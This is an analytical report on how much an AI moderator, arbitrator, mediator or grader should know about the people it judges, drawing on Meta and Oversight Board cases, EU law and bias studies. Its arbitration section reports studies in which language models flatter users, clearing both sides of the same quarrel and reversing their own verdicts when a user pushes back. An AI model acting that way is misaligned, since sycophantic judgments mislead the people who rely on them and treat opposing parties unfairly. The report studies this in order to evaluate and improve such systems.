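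Heavier sanctions for repeat offenders aren't always best either. Polinsky and Rubinfeld, in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, found that the best second fine depends on what people gain by offending. In one of their four cases it may need to be higher than the first, in another it may need to be lower, and in the other two it should stay the same. Incentive arguments depend on such details. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, argue that Enoch and colleagues got some of the incentives wrong in civil cases, and that lawsuits over toxic substances provide a much better incentive argument for relying on statistics.

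Outside moderation, the argument applies most clearly to grading. If a grader moved each new mark towards the student's earlier ones, a weak student would gain less by working hard on an essay and a strong student would lose less by being lazy. Similarly, a contractor would have less reason to perform the current contract well if reputation settled every dispute. The argument has almost no force in triage, because a hospital's ranking rules don't influence whether people get heart disease.

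## Should content moderation depend on who posted?

Moderation already happens in steps, so a platform can easily do what courts do and consider an author's record when choosing a sanction but not when deciding whether a post broke a rule. A system flags posts that may break a rule, and a model or a person decides whether each one does. If it does, the platform chooses a sanction, and the author can appeal. The platform could use information about the author at any step, but the reasons for using it are much better at some steps than at others.

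### Choosing which posts to examine

Using an author's history does the least harm when detecting posts for review, provided that the reviewer then judges each post without considering that history. Account age is a common signal. Reddit's AutoModerator, a tool that applies rules written by a community's volunteer moderators, can hold posts from accounts younger than a set number of days until a moderator has looked at them. This only delays an honest newcomer's post. Past strikes against an account could also move its posts up the review queue, as could a high follower count, since a harmful post from a large account reaches more people before anyone removes it.

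Moderators only find violations in the posts they review, so reviewing some authors more closely can make them wrongly appear to break the rules more often. Suppose two authors each break a rule in 5% of their posts, and a platform reviews every post by the author with previous strikes but only a fifth of the other author's. After 100 posts each, reviewers who make no mistakes will have found about five violations by the author with strikes and one by the other, which will seem to justify the extra scrutiny. The platform can avoid this mistake by estimating violation rates from a random sample of posts.

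Some rules are about accounts rather than individual posts. A single link to a shop is usually fine, but an account that posts the link 500 times in an hour is sending spam. Those 500 posts are the evidence that the account broke the rule against spam, so a system needs access to them to apply the rule. More generally, only a system that keeps some history can detect misuse spread over several messages.

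In the Polish curtain case, the profile was evidence about a post, but sometimes the platform is judging the profile itself. In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account whose picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta would have removed the same picture from an ordinary post, but saw its use as a profile picture as showing the account's purpose. The Board announced in December that it would review the ban.

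### Deciding whether a post breaks the rule

Most rules prohibit a kind of post, whoever wrote it, so the main argument for showing the system an author's record when it checks a post for violations is accuracy. Past strikes may help predict whether an ambiguous post is a violation, but the system will then treat identical posts from different authors differently.

Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, tested how much such context helps in moderating comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. They took 62,320 comments that moderators had deleted and an equal number they had left online, so guessing would be right half the time. They summarised each author's history as the share of the author's comments outside the test data that were still online. The table shows the results for an LSTM, a small neural network,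 which they trained on the newspaper's own decisions.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Comment | 66.1% |
| Comment and article title | 69.9% |
| Comment, title and author's history | 72.9% |
| Comment, title and topic | 70.3% |
| Comment, title, topic and author's history | 73.3% |

The history seems to add three percentage points in each comparison, slightly less than the article's title added. But the models that received the history also had a more advanced design, which may explain part of the gain.

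The test also counted whatever the newspaper's moderators had done as correct. If they were quicker to delete comments by people they already distrusted, an author's history would help a model predict those deletions too, raising its score even if it had become no better at recognising violations. The formula for the history also doesn't exclude comments posted after the one under review, which a real moderator could not have seen.

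The same information did not improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy, which was 63.2% with the comment alone and 63.1% with the title and the author's history added. The small networks had learned from past decisions how much weight to give the history, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was only given it as a number in its prompt. That model is several generations old, and a current one might use the number better.

More recently, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* tested other kinds of context on systems that had to decide whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. Adding precedents raised the score of one model, Jev, by 5 to 22 points in three evaluations. Another model, Laya, benefited much less and often detected a violation without identifying the right rule. On one of the tests, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7 even with its best full context, while a system that never found a violation would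 score 50. If a model that interprets posts this unreliably were also given the author's record, that record could influence many of its decisions.

EU law gives platforms considerable freedom to decide whether an author's record affects moderation. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' rights, but it doesn't forbid them to consult that record. A platform could argue that a strike count is objective information, and an author could reply that a verdict on one post isn't objective if it depends on other posts. The article also requires platforms to describe their moderation procedures, including algorithmic decision-making, in their terms and conditions, so a platform that lets strikes influence verdicts should tell its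 users.

The newspaper study found a gain of about three points, some of which may reflect the models' design or the moderators' own habits. That seems too small to justify removing one person's joke while leaving up an identical joke from someone else. The better default is to withhold the poster's conduct record until the system has ruled on the post.

### When the meaning depends on the speaker

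Reclaimed slurs are the best argument against completely hiding the author's identity from the moderator. A gay man may proudly call himself a slur that a stranger shouts at him as an insult, and a platform that removes both uses silences the people its rule was meant to protect.

*Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' overall agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The systems agreed least with the annotators on the slur reclaimed within Black communities.

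Chance and Chang, who ran the audit, then added an explanation of reclaimed use to the prompts of the systems that allowed it. This helped some systems and hurt others. ShieldGemma became better at recognising reclaimed slurs, but mainly because it was less likely to classify any slur as hateful, including those that were. The general-purpose models in the audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, and newer ones may classify such posts more accurately.

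The audit didn't test whether knowing the author would have helped, because the systems saw only the post and the annotators assumed that its author belonged to the group. Two other studies tested identity information more directly. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) found that models often flagged harmless speech by gender-queer people, and that telling the models who the author was brought only limited improvement.

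In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used Italian and Spanish tweets containing terms related to LGBTQ+ people. Their baseline model took each tweet and its author's public biography as input. They then added a second model, trained to recognise signs that an author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. Scores fell slightly in both languages, though not significantly. Because the baseline already used the biographies, this result shows only that explicitly modelling identity added no benefit, not that biographies are useless.

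One reason may be that belonging to a group doesn't determine how someone uses a word. Software classed 430 of the 1,086 Italian tweets as showing affiliation or solidarity with the community, but only 207 tweets used the term in a reclaimed way. Even if all 207 were among the 430, more than half of the 430 used it differently. Some users may have been quoting an insult or describing themselves neutrally. *Policy Over Purpose* points out that members of a group also sometimes use slurs for that group to hurt one another.

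If the rule makes membership relevant, the platform should give the system what the author has chosen to say about it in public, along with the surrounding conversation. The system shouldn't guess, because software that infers people's sexual orientation from their posts invades their privacy and will fail to recognize members who don't write in ways it treats as typical of the group. Where the post and conversation leave real doubt, the platform can ask the author or send the case to a person who knows the community.

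### Choosing the sanction

Once a platform has found a violation, it has to decide how to prevent the next one. The author's record is relevant to that decision, even though it wasn't relevant to whether the post broke a rule. If an author has ignored nine warnings, a tenth probably won't work, and the platform can't tell that from the latest post.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two systems Meta uses to penalize accounts. In the strike system, a first strike usually brings a warning, later strikes bring restrictions, and Meta disables the account at a set threshold. Strikes expire after a year, which limits how long a mistaken strike can contribute to further strikes. For most violations, Meta gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. In the other system, which the Board calls "one and done", Meta can disable an account for one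 sufficiently grave violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

The decision, published in June 2026, was the Board's first on a permanent account ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The account was close to the strike threshold but had not crossed it, and Meta had restricted it ten times in a year. The Board upheld the ban mainly because of the threats. It also considered the account's response to earlier strikes, which it called "relevant, albeit not dispositive", because the number of strikes showed that warnings had not worked.

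The Board therefore used the strikes to decide whether a permanent ban was proportionate, and didn't need them to find that a bullseye on someone's face is a threat. To judge how serious the threat was, it did use other information about the poster. The journalist alleged that he had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, and the Board thought her submissions supported the credibility of the threats. That seems right, because a rule about credible threats makes some facts about the speaker relevant, as a rule about reclaimed slurs does.

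The Board also considered the man's follower count. He was not a public figure, and the Board concluded that his large following was stronger evidence that his threats could cause imminent harm than that he spoke in the public interest.

The size of his audience also determined which penalties were available. Between a warning and a permanent ban, Instagram's only penalty is to stop an account from broadcasting live, a feature that requires more than 1,000 followers. A small account could therefore accumulate strikes with no consequence beyond warnings, then be permanently banned. The Board suggested suspending the ability to post for a set period instead. It also found that Meta had published two different thresholds for a 30-day restriction on creating content, five strikes on one page and ten on another. Users had no way of knowing when the restriction would apply, so it couldn't deter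 them.

The Board was also worried about how much discretion reviewers have in "one and done" cases. Meta told it that reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which is so broad that two reviewers could reach different outcomes from the same facts. An AI system with the same instruction and years of someone's posts would have even more room to find a reason to ban them. A platform could reduce this risk by giving the system only the facts relevant to the sanction, such as the number, dates and severity of earlier violations.

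Article 23 of the Digital Services Act comes close to such a list. It requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must consider at least how many illegal items the person posted, what proportion of their posts were illegal, how serious the illegal items were and, where possible, what the person intended. The proportion matters because ten illegal posts out of 20 suggest an account devoted to breaking the law, while ten out of 20,000 may come from a busy user who is occasionally careless.

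Under the same article, platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The article doesn't cover posts that break only the platform's own rules, so most strike systems fall under Article 14's more general duty.

### Cross-check and the treatment of famous users

Platforms can also treat a post more leniently because of who wrote it. Under a programme called cross-check, which the Wall Street Journal exposed in 2021, Meta protected certain users from mistaken removals. Meta normally removed a post when its first assessment found that the post broke the rules, but if the user was on a list that included politicians, celebrities and business partners, the post stayed up until further reviewers had examined it.

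In an advisory opinion of December 2022, the Oversight Board found that this extra review took more than five days on average. It also discussed a famous footballer who posted intimate images of a woman without her consent in 2019. Meta removed the post but didn't disable the account, which was the usual sanction. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights.

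There is a reasonable argument for giving extra review to posts with a large audience, because a wrongful removal deprives more people of something they were entitled to see. But a violation that stays up also harms more people. If a large audience multiplies both the harm of a wrongful removal, c, and the harm of leaving a violation up, d, by k, then the threshold for removing a post becomes

kc/(kc + kd) = c/(c + d),

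the same as before. Any mistake now costs more, so the platform has good reason to spend more effort on getting the decision right, but no reason to favour the author. It has even less reason to leave an apparently serious violation up for five days, by which time most of the audience may have seen it. The Board recommended hiding such posts while the review was under way.

Who complains can matter too. Meta reviewed the posts about the journalist as a group only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board observed that someone without those connections would have had no recourse.

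When a platform removes political speech, people outside it can't easily tell an error from bias. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics complained of suppression. The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded with a statement on election integrity (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta could help settle such disputes by running a swap test on the removed posts, changing only the account that published them, and letting outsiders check the results.

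### Appealing to another machine

In March 2026 Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for supposed fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts her case from a New York Times investigation. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

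These complaints don't show that Meta's AI makes more mistakes than its staff. Meta said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. But we can't tell from that comparison how many mistakes the new tools make. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. If one ban in 10,000 were wrong, each billion bans would include 100,000 mistakes.

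The reports also don't show that anyone's record caused a mistaken ban, but they do show that an account's record may not reflect its owner's behavior. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Several people who wrote to the Board told similar stories. In such cases, every strike may correctly describe what the account did, and a system that uses only the strikes can't detect that someone else was responsible. The owner therefore needs a chance to explain.

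The Board therefore wants people to be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and to keep access to their history of violations even after losing the account. It also points out that an appeal is not effective if it sends the same information through the same automated process. Withholding the first verdict from the second reviewer would help, since models that see an earlier verdict correct fewer mistakes. However, if someone appeals the length of a suspension, the reviewer needs to see the earlier strikes, because the person may be disputing whether those strikes are correct or how much they should count.

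The Digital Services Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must state the facts and circumstances it relied on and how it used automation, if it did. If a stored profile contributed to the decision, a notice that mentions only the post would seem not to meet this requirement. Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, which can't be solely automated. The Act doesn't specify how closely staff must review a complaint, so a platform might try to comply by having someone quickly approve whatever the model recommends.

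Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body that is independent of both sides and whose members' pay doesn't depend on the outcome. The process is free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body can't impose a binding settlement. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so this route should have been open to them even after Meta refused another review. An outside body also wouldn't already have the user's record on the platform. If Meta wanted it to consider someone's strikes, Meta would have to submit them, and under a fair procedure the user could then respond to them.

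### Filters that a reader chooses

A platform can also personalize moderation for each reader. Bluesky lets people subscribe to services that label posts, then choose whether posts with a given label are hidden, shown behind a warning or shown normally. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might hide posts about dieting that most people find harmless. Such a filter can use detailed information about its user without being unfair to authors, because it doesn't decide whether anyone broke a rule and everyone else can still see the post.

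This stops being true if the platform makes the choice for its users. If a filter is on by default and hardly anyone changes it, an author whose posts it hides loses most of their audience without breaking a rule. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets authors challenge a platform's decision to restrict the visibility of a post, and a default filter looks much more like such a decision than a setting the reader picked. A platform should also keep readers' choices out of the conduct record. Otherwise, an unpopular author could collect something like strikes just because many people prefer not to read their posts.

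Personal filters can't replace common rules, because some posts harm people who never see them. Instagram could have hidden the bullseye posts from the journalist, but the account's 70,000 followers would still have seen her face as a target.

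## What may an AI arbitrator or mediator know about the parties?

A moderator judges one author at a time, but a dispute has two parties, and information that helps one usually hurts the other. How much a neutral third party should know depends on whether it is arbitrating or mediating. An arbitrator decides who is right and issues an award that binds both parties. A mediator can't impose an outcome but helps the parties find a settlement they both prefer to continuing the dispute.

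### How the AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in 2025, becoming the first major arbitral institution to use AI to generate awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). According to the association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool still covered only construction disputes at the time, and the association expected to expand it later that year.

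The parties can check the model's summaries of their own submissions and comment on its account of the whole case, which includes a timeline and the main issues. Only the human arbitrator sees the later stages and can give the model feedback on its analysis before it drafts the award. The parties therefore cannot correct how the model weighs the two sides.

The American Arbitration Association reports that construction cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These figures don't measure whether the awards are impartial. To judge that, we would need to know who won and whether the same party would have won under a different name.

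The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the draft award cites the record. An arbitrator can check those citations but will find it much harder to notice evidence that the draft left out. A Canadian decision has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors.

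### Two ways that memory could favour one side

Suppose a roofing company spends a month preparing its claim with a chatbot, which stores a note that the main contractor's late drawings caused the delay. If that note reaches the model that drafts the award, the main contractor has to overcome an argument it has never seen. The ban on private communication with a judge exists to prevent this.

An AI system used in arbitration can draw on information from outside the case without anyone intending it. An institution might store its simulator sessions where its arbitration model can retrieve them. Many arbitrators also practise as lawyers, and if one uses a personal AI assistant to analyse the pleadings, the assistant may have stored information from the arbitrator's work for a client in the same industry.

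The association's Resolution Simulator could also give one party an advantage, even without any memory. A company could run ten versions of its argument through the simulator and file the most successful one, so its opponent would face an argument already tuned to the model.

The second route is through *repeat players*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter's term for parties that appear in many cases. The association trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown. If those awards kept the parties' names, the model may have learned a pattern about a large contractor but nothing about a homeowner with a single dispute. The pattern could help the contractor, or hurt it if it had often lost, but either way it would come from disputes that the current opponent knows nothing about. Deleting the names would prevent the model from learning about particular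 companies, but it could still learn that earlier arbitrators tended to believe contractors.

Human arbitrators address similar problems by disclosing their connections. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the US Supreme Court threw out an arbitration award in a construction dispute because the supposedly neutral arbitrator had not revealed that one side's contractor had paid him about $12,000 over several years for engineering consulting. The losing party didn't accuse him of actual bias. The International Bar Association's guidelines call for arbitrators to disclose if the same party has appointed them at least twice in the past three years.

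*Halliburton v Chubb* (2020) is closer to the problem of memory. An arbitrator in a dispute between Halliburton and its insurer accepted another appointment involving the same insurer and the same oil-rig disaster. The UK Supreme Court held that he should have told Halliburton about it, but did not remove him. Part of the concern was that the insurer could learn in one case how he responded to arguments that mattered in the other. A company that uses the simulator before filing gets a similar advantage, so the institution should at least tell the opponent and give the opponent the same access.

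Research on human arbitration suggests that parties who arbitrate often do better, but not always because arbitrators favour them. In a 2011 study of American Arbitration Association employment cases, Alexander Colvin found that employees won less often against employers with repeated cases, and even less often if the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator. Arbitrators may want future business, but large employers may also have better lawyers and settle the claims they expect to lose. In securities disputes, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones, because firms knew more than consumers about the candidates.

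A model doesn't earn fees, which removes one of these explanations, although the institution that runs it still earns them. The companies' own knowledge remains, and may become more valuable because one model is easier to study than hundreds of arbitrators.

It is still unknown whether either route has affected an award drafted by AI. Experiments have shown that one-sided notes can change a model's answer, but they tested assistants, not arbitrators. An institution could test the first route by adding one party's simulator session to the prompt in old cases, and the second by replacing a frequent party's name with an unknown one.

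### Telling both parties that they are right

Many people now ask a chatbot about a quarrel before they approach a lawyer or mediator. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when both sides do so in *ELEPHANT*, a test of flattery in language models. They took 1,591 posts about personal quarrels from a Reddit forum whose readers had found the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged the narrator of each version either at fault or not at fault, with no other answer allowed.

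In one post, a daughter asked whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asked whether she was wrong to have called her daughter young and stupid. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the disputes.

The score on this swap test counts only the disputes that the user wins both times. A model that ignored the stories and cleared narrators at random 70% of the time would score 49%. It would also blame both narrators in 9% of disputes, which a model that always favoured the user would never do. The 48% could therefore come from either flattery or carelessness, and neither is acceptable in a judge.

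*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 of these pairs. It compared the API, the interface developers use to build software, with the consumer apps. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
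| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The study used a fresh conversation for every prompt, so earlier chats can't explain the difference. The companies' hidden instructions for their apps might explain it, but the study couldn't isolate their effect. An institution would probably build its arbitrator through an API, while the parties would use the apps. The institution's tests could therefore look reassuring even if both parties had already received answers from the same model clearing them of blame.

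In an arbitration the model reads both accounts together, so it can't simply agree with whoever is telling the story. ELEPHANT's result is more worrying for mediation, because two people who have each been told they did nothing wrong have less reason to compromise. The result is also a reason to keep private sessions out of the arbitrator's prompt, since a verdict the model gave in one may reflect only which party was asking.

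### How much advocacy and retelling change the verdict

Even a model that knows nothing about the parties can favour the one with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis measured this with 15 split-decision appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The study assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits mattered, each should have won about half the time.

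The more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and about 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the advocates with the largest gap in ability met, the better one won between 63% and more than 90%. Each pair had only about 100 trials, so luck alone would push the average up to around 54%. The choice of advocate therefore had only a slight effect on the least persuadable judges but a large effect on the most persuadable ones.

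A hearing is meant to allow some of this, because a good advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this when they gave one copy of an advocate model a summary of the arguments from the real case. It beat the copy without the summary in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so they don't provide a firm standard either.

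Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. The rate was 11% to 18% for the larger Claude, Gemini and GPT models, and highest for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-nano had seemed the hardest judge to persuade, but good advocates apparently failed to sway it because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

Another test shows the danger of letting a party argue with the model alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided each case without arguments, then received an argument for the other side. It reached the opposite decision in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the facts and that argument, and in 55% when the prompt also contained its first decision, with the argument as the user's reply. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, which largely disappears when two opposed parties argue.

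When the human arbitrator gives the AI Arbitrator feedback on its analysis, the exchange resembles the conversation in which Claude gave way so often. If the underlying model behaves similarly, it will adopt the arbitrator's prejudices instead of exposing them.

How someone tells a story can also change the result. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 Reddit quarrels, both as originally posted and in edited versions. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about how often verdicts changed when a model judged the same text again. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Across all the edits, 58% of the changed verdicts reversed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest only divided the blame differently.

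Denying fault could backfire. One man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A party without a lawyer could easily write such a sentence, which a lawyer would probably delete.

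The models in that study are old, and contract disputes are usually judged by firmer standards than quarrels about tea. But the finding is directly relevant to the AI Arbitrator, which retells both parties' submissions as a single account. The parties can confirm that every fact in it is correct without realising that the retelling has changed how the model will assign blame.

An institution can detect some of these problems by running each case several times, switching the order of the parties and replacing the summary with their original submissions. If the verdict changes, the human arbitrator should decide the case without seeing a draft award. The system could also ask both parties the same questions before it analyses the dispute, which would help someone without a lawyer supply a missing fact.

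### What a mediator needs to know

Suppose a builder claims $100,000 from a homeowner, who offers $40,000. The builder would accept $60,000 because wages are due next week, and the homeowner would pay $80,000 to have the roof finished before winter, but neither will admit this to the other. A mediator who has heard this from each of them separately knows that a deal is possible, and can suggest $70,000 now in return for a firm completion date.

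A mediator needs personal information that an arbitrator should not have. The builder's wages and the homeowner's fear of winter do not affect what the contract requires, but they do affect which settlement would suit the parties. Professional standards in the United States allow mediators to meet the parties separately, but forbid them from passing on what they learn there without consent.

One-sided information is still dangerous. A system that stores only the homeowner's limit could steer the talks towards $80,000, and one that stores only the builder's could steer them towards $60,000. In either case, the $20,000 between the limits would go to the party whose limit the system lacked. Both parties would have agreed to the result, so neither would have an obvious reason to complain.

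The best-known experiment in AI mediation used every participant's personal information in the same way. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system it tested, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*. Members of small groups in Britain privately wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and a second used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then chose a draft by combining the predicted rankings under a voting rule that counted everyone equally. The members criticised that draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

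More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers warned that the system couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Google DeepMind has since released code for running the procedure with other language models.

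The Habermas Machine made a separate prediction for each participant from what that person had written about the question being discussed. It used the equivalent of a case file, with no memory of earlier conversations. Its example therefore supports asking every party about their interests, but not looking those interests up in a stored profile.

It is also an imperfect guide to disputes about money. Participants had little reason to misstate their opinions, but a builder who knows that software will estimate their lowest acceptable offer has a strong reason to exaggerate it.

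### When the mediator becomes the arbitrator

These differences suggest that mediators should be allowed to hold confidences from both sides, but arbitrators should not be allowed to base decisions on them. The restriction on arbitrators should apply even if both parties confide equally. Equal access removes the favouritism, but each party still loses the chance to answer what the other said.

The line is hardest to maintain in med-arb, a procedure in which the same person mediates and then decides the case if the talks fail. The builder has told the person who may decide the case that $60,000 would be enough. That figure has no bearing on what the homeowner owes, but it could easily become an anchor for the award. Hong Kong and Singapore allow med-arb if the parties consent, but if the mediation fails, the arbitrator must tell all the parties any confidential information that is material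 to the case. This restores the right to reply, but parties who know the rule will confide less during mediation.

Software allows a better arrangement because the institution can start the arbitration in a new session that contains nothing from the mediation, whereas a person can't forget the builder's limit. The separation also has to cover the human arbitrator and any stored notes, and someone independent of the parties should be able to check the logs. The institution also shouldn't train the arbitration model on its mediation transcripts.

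A mediator should use confidences only from the present dispute. An insurer might mediate 200 claims with the same system, which could learn that the insurer usually pays more than it first offers. Using that knowledge would help a claimant who appears only once. But the insurer revealed its limits to settle the earlier claims, and it would stop revealing them if the system used them to help the next claimant.

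Even a mediator that knows equally much about both parties can suggest any figure between $60,000 and $80,000. It doesn't have to give reasons, and the parties have no ruling to appeal. An institution should therefore run swap tests on its system, exchanging the parties' names and histories while keeping their interests and limits fixed, to see whether the proposed figure changes.

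## Should an AI grader know whose work it is marking?

Universities faced this question long before AI, and many now have students put a number instead of a name on their exam scripts. An AI grader could easily work the same way. The case for doing so depends on how much knowing the student distorts marks, and on whether a mark is meant to describe the essay or the student who wrote it.

### What human markers do with a name

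*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 experiments with 1,935 graders who learned something about a student besides the work, such as ethnic background, an educational difficulty, unattractive looks or poor earlier results. This information shifted marks by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 64th percentile. No kind of information had a significantly larger effect than the others, so the analysis gives no reason to think that earlier results are safer to reveal than ethnicity.

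One experiment came close to testing how a grader's memory of a student affects marks. In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (Malouff, Stein and colleagues, 2014), 159 lecturers and teaching assistants marked the same piece of written work. Some had first graded a good oral presentation by the student, some had graded a poor one, and the rest had seen neither. Those who had seen the good presentation gave higher marks than those who had seen the poor one, with the third group in between. This halo effect can also arise within a single exam. According to guidance from the University of Zurich, a strong first answer may raise the marks for later ones when a marker goes through a whole script at once. An institution that grades with a model can avoid this by sending it each answer separately.

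Anonymous marking has had less visible effects in practice. Hinton and Higson (2017) used records of 30,674 students at a British university that introduced anonymous marking in 2005 for *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking*. The estimated gap between White and Black students fell from 5.7 to 5.3 percentage points in written exams and from 3.3 to 2.4 in coursework. But it also fell in oral exams, from 4.9 to 2.5, even though the examiner can see the student. Something other than anonymity, perhaps better teaching, was probably narrowing the gaps.

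These results don't contradict the experiments. Markers' fondness for some students and grudges against others can cancel out in group averages, as opposite errors can in a swap test, so anonymity could remove both biases without changing the gap between any two groups.

Knowing the student can also raise marks for disadvantaged groups. *Discrimination in Grading?* compares German pupils' results on anonymously graded tests with their teachers' ratings. Pupils from ethnic minorities scored lower than other pupils on the tests, but the gap was significantly smaller in the ratings. The study concludes that teachers were biased in favour of minority pupils, though the teachers may also have noticed abilities that the tests missed.

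Clear criteria may help as much as anonymity. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, published in Education Next, describes an experiment in which 1,549 American teachers assessed a second-grader's story containing a subtle hint that its author was Black or White. Teachers rated the story lower for the apparently Black author when they used a vague grade-level standard, but not when they used a rubric with specific criteria.

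### When a model remembers the rest of the class

Information about other students can also affect a language model's marks. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast marked graduate reports differently when other students' reports and marks were still in its prompt (p < 0.001). Marks did not differ significantly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order (p = 0.151), so the history seems to have shifted the general level of the marks regardless of which reports came first.

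The order still affected which students did well. The consistency between the rankings from the two orders was only 0.532, and between those from the reverse order and the fresh sessions it was 0.511. Repeated runs without history on all 180 reports had matched at 0.67 or better, so ordinary randomness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

It is less clear that the history made the marks worse. The fresh sessions placed only one or two more of the weak reports in the bottom fifth, and the fresh sessions and the reverse order each placed six of the 12 in the bottom 40%. A report counted as weak if one of five teaching assistants had given it a B or lower and the student had not appealed, which is a rough standard for judging a model.

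None of the history concerned the student whose report Grok was marking, so the experiment shows that a model can't be relied on to ignore irrelevant text, but not whether a student's own earlier essays would mislead it. A better test would adapt the experiment with oral presentations. The model would mark the same essay after reading a good earlier essay by the student, a poor one or none. A fourth version, with a stranger's essay, would show how much of the effect came from the longer prompt alone. Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy (2026), in *EDUBIAS*, had six models score 40 essays with and without a simulated user's past conversations, but they varied who the user was and didn't vary the quality of the student's earlier writing.

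Human markers also remember other students' work, with good reason. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that they calibrate on sample answers, revise the marking scheme when unexpected answers turn up, and compare borderline cases. It also mentions Grade-Like-a-Human, a system that carries memory from one answer to the next to keep its marks consistent. Such a system needs to retain the marking standard but not who wrote each answer. An institution could get much of the same benefit by showing the model the same marked sample answers before every script, so that no student's mark depends on which scripts were marked earlier.

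A model can also mark very well without knowing anything about the student. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* tested models on 570 students' computer vision exams, marked out of 35. The best model differed from the average of two human graders by 1.64 marks on average, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. The model saw only the question, the marking scheme, a reference solution and the student's code. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their error, but the model also beat a human grader in a fairer test.

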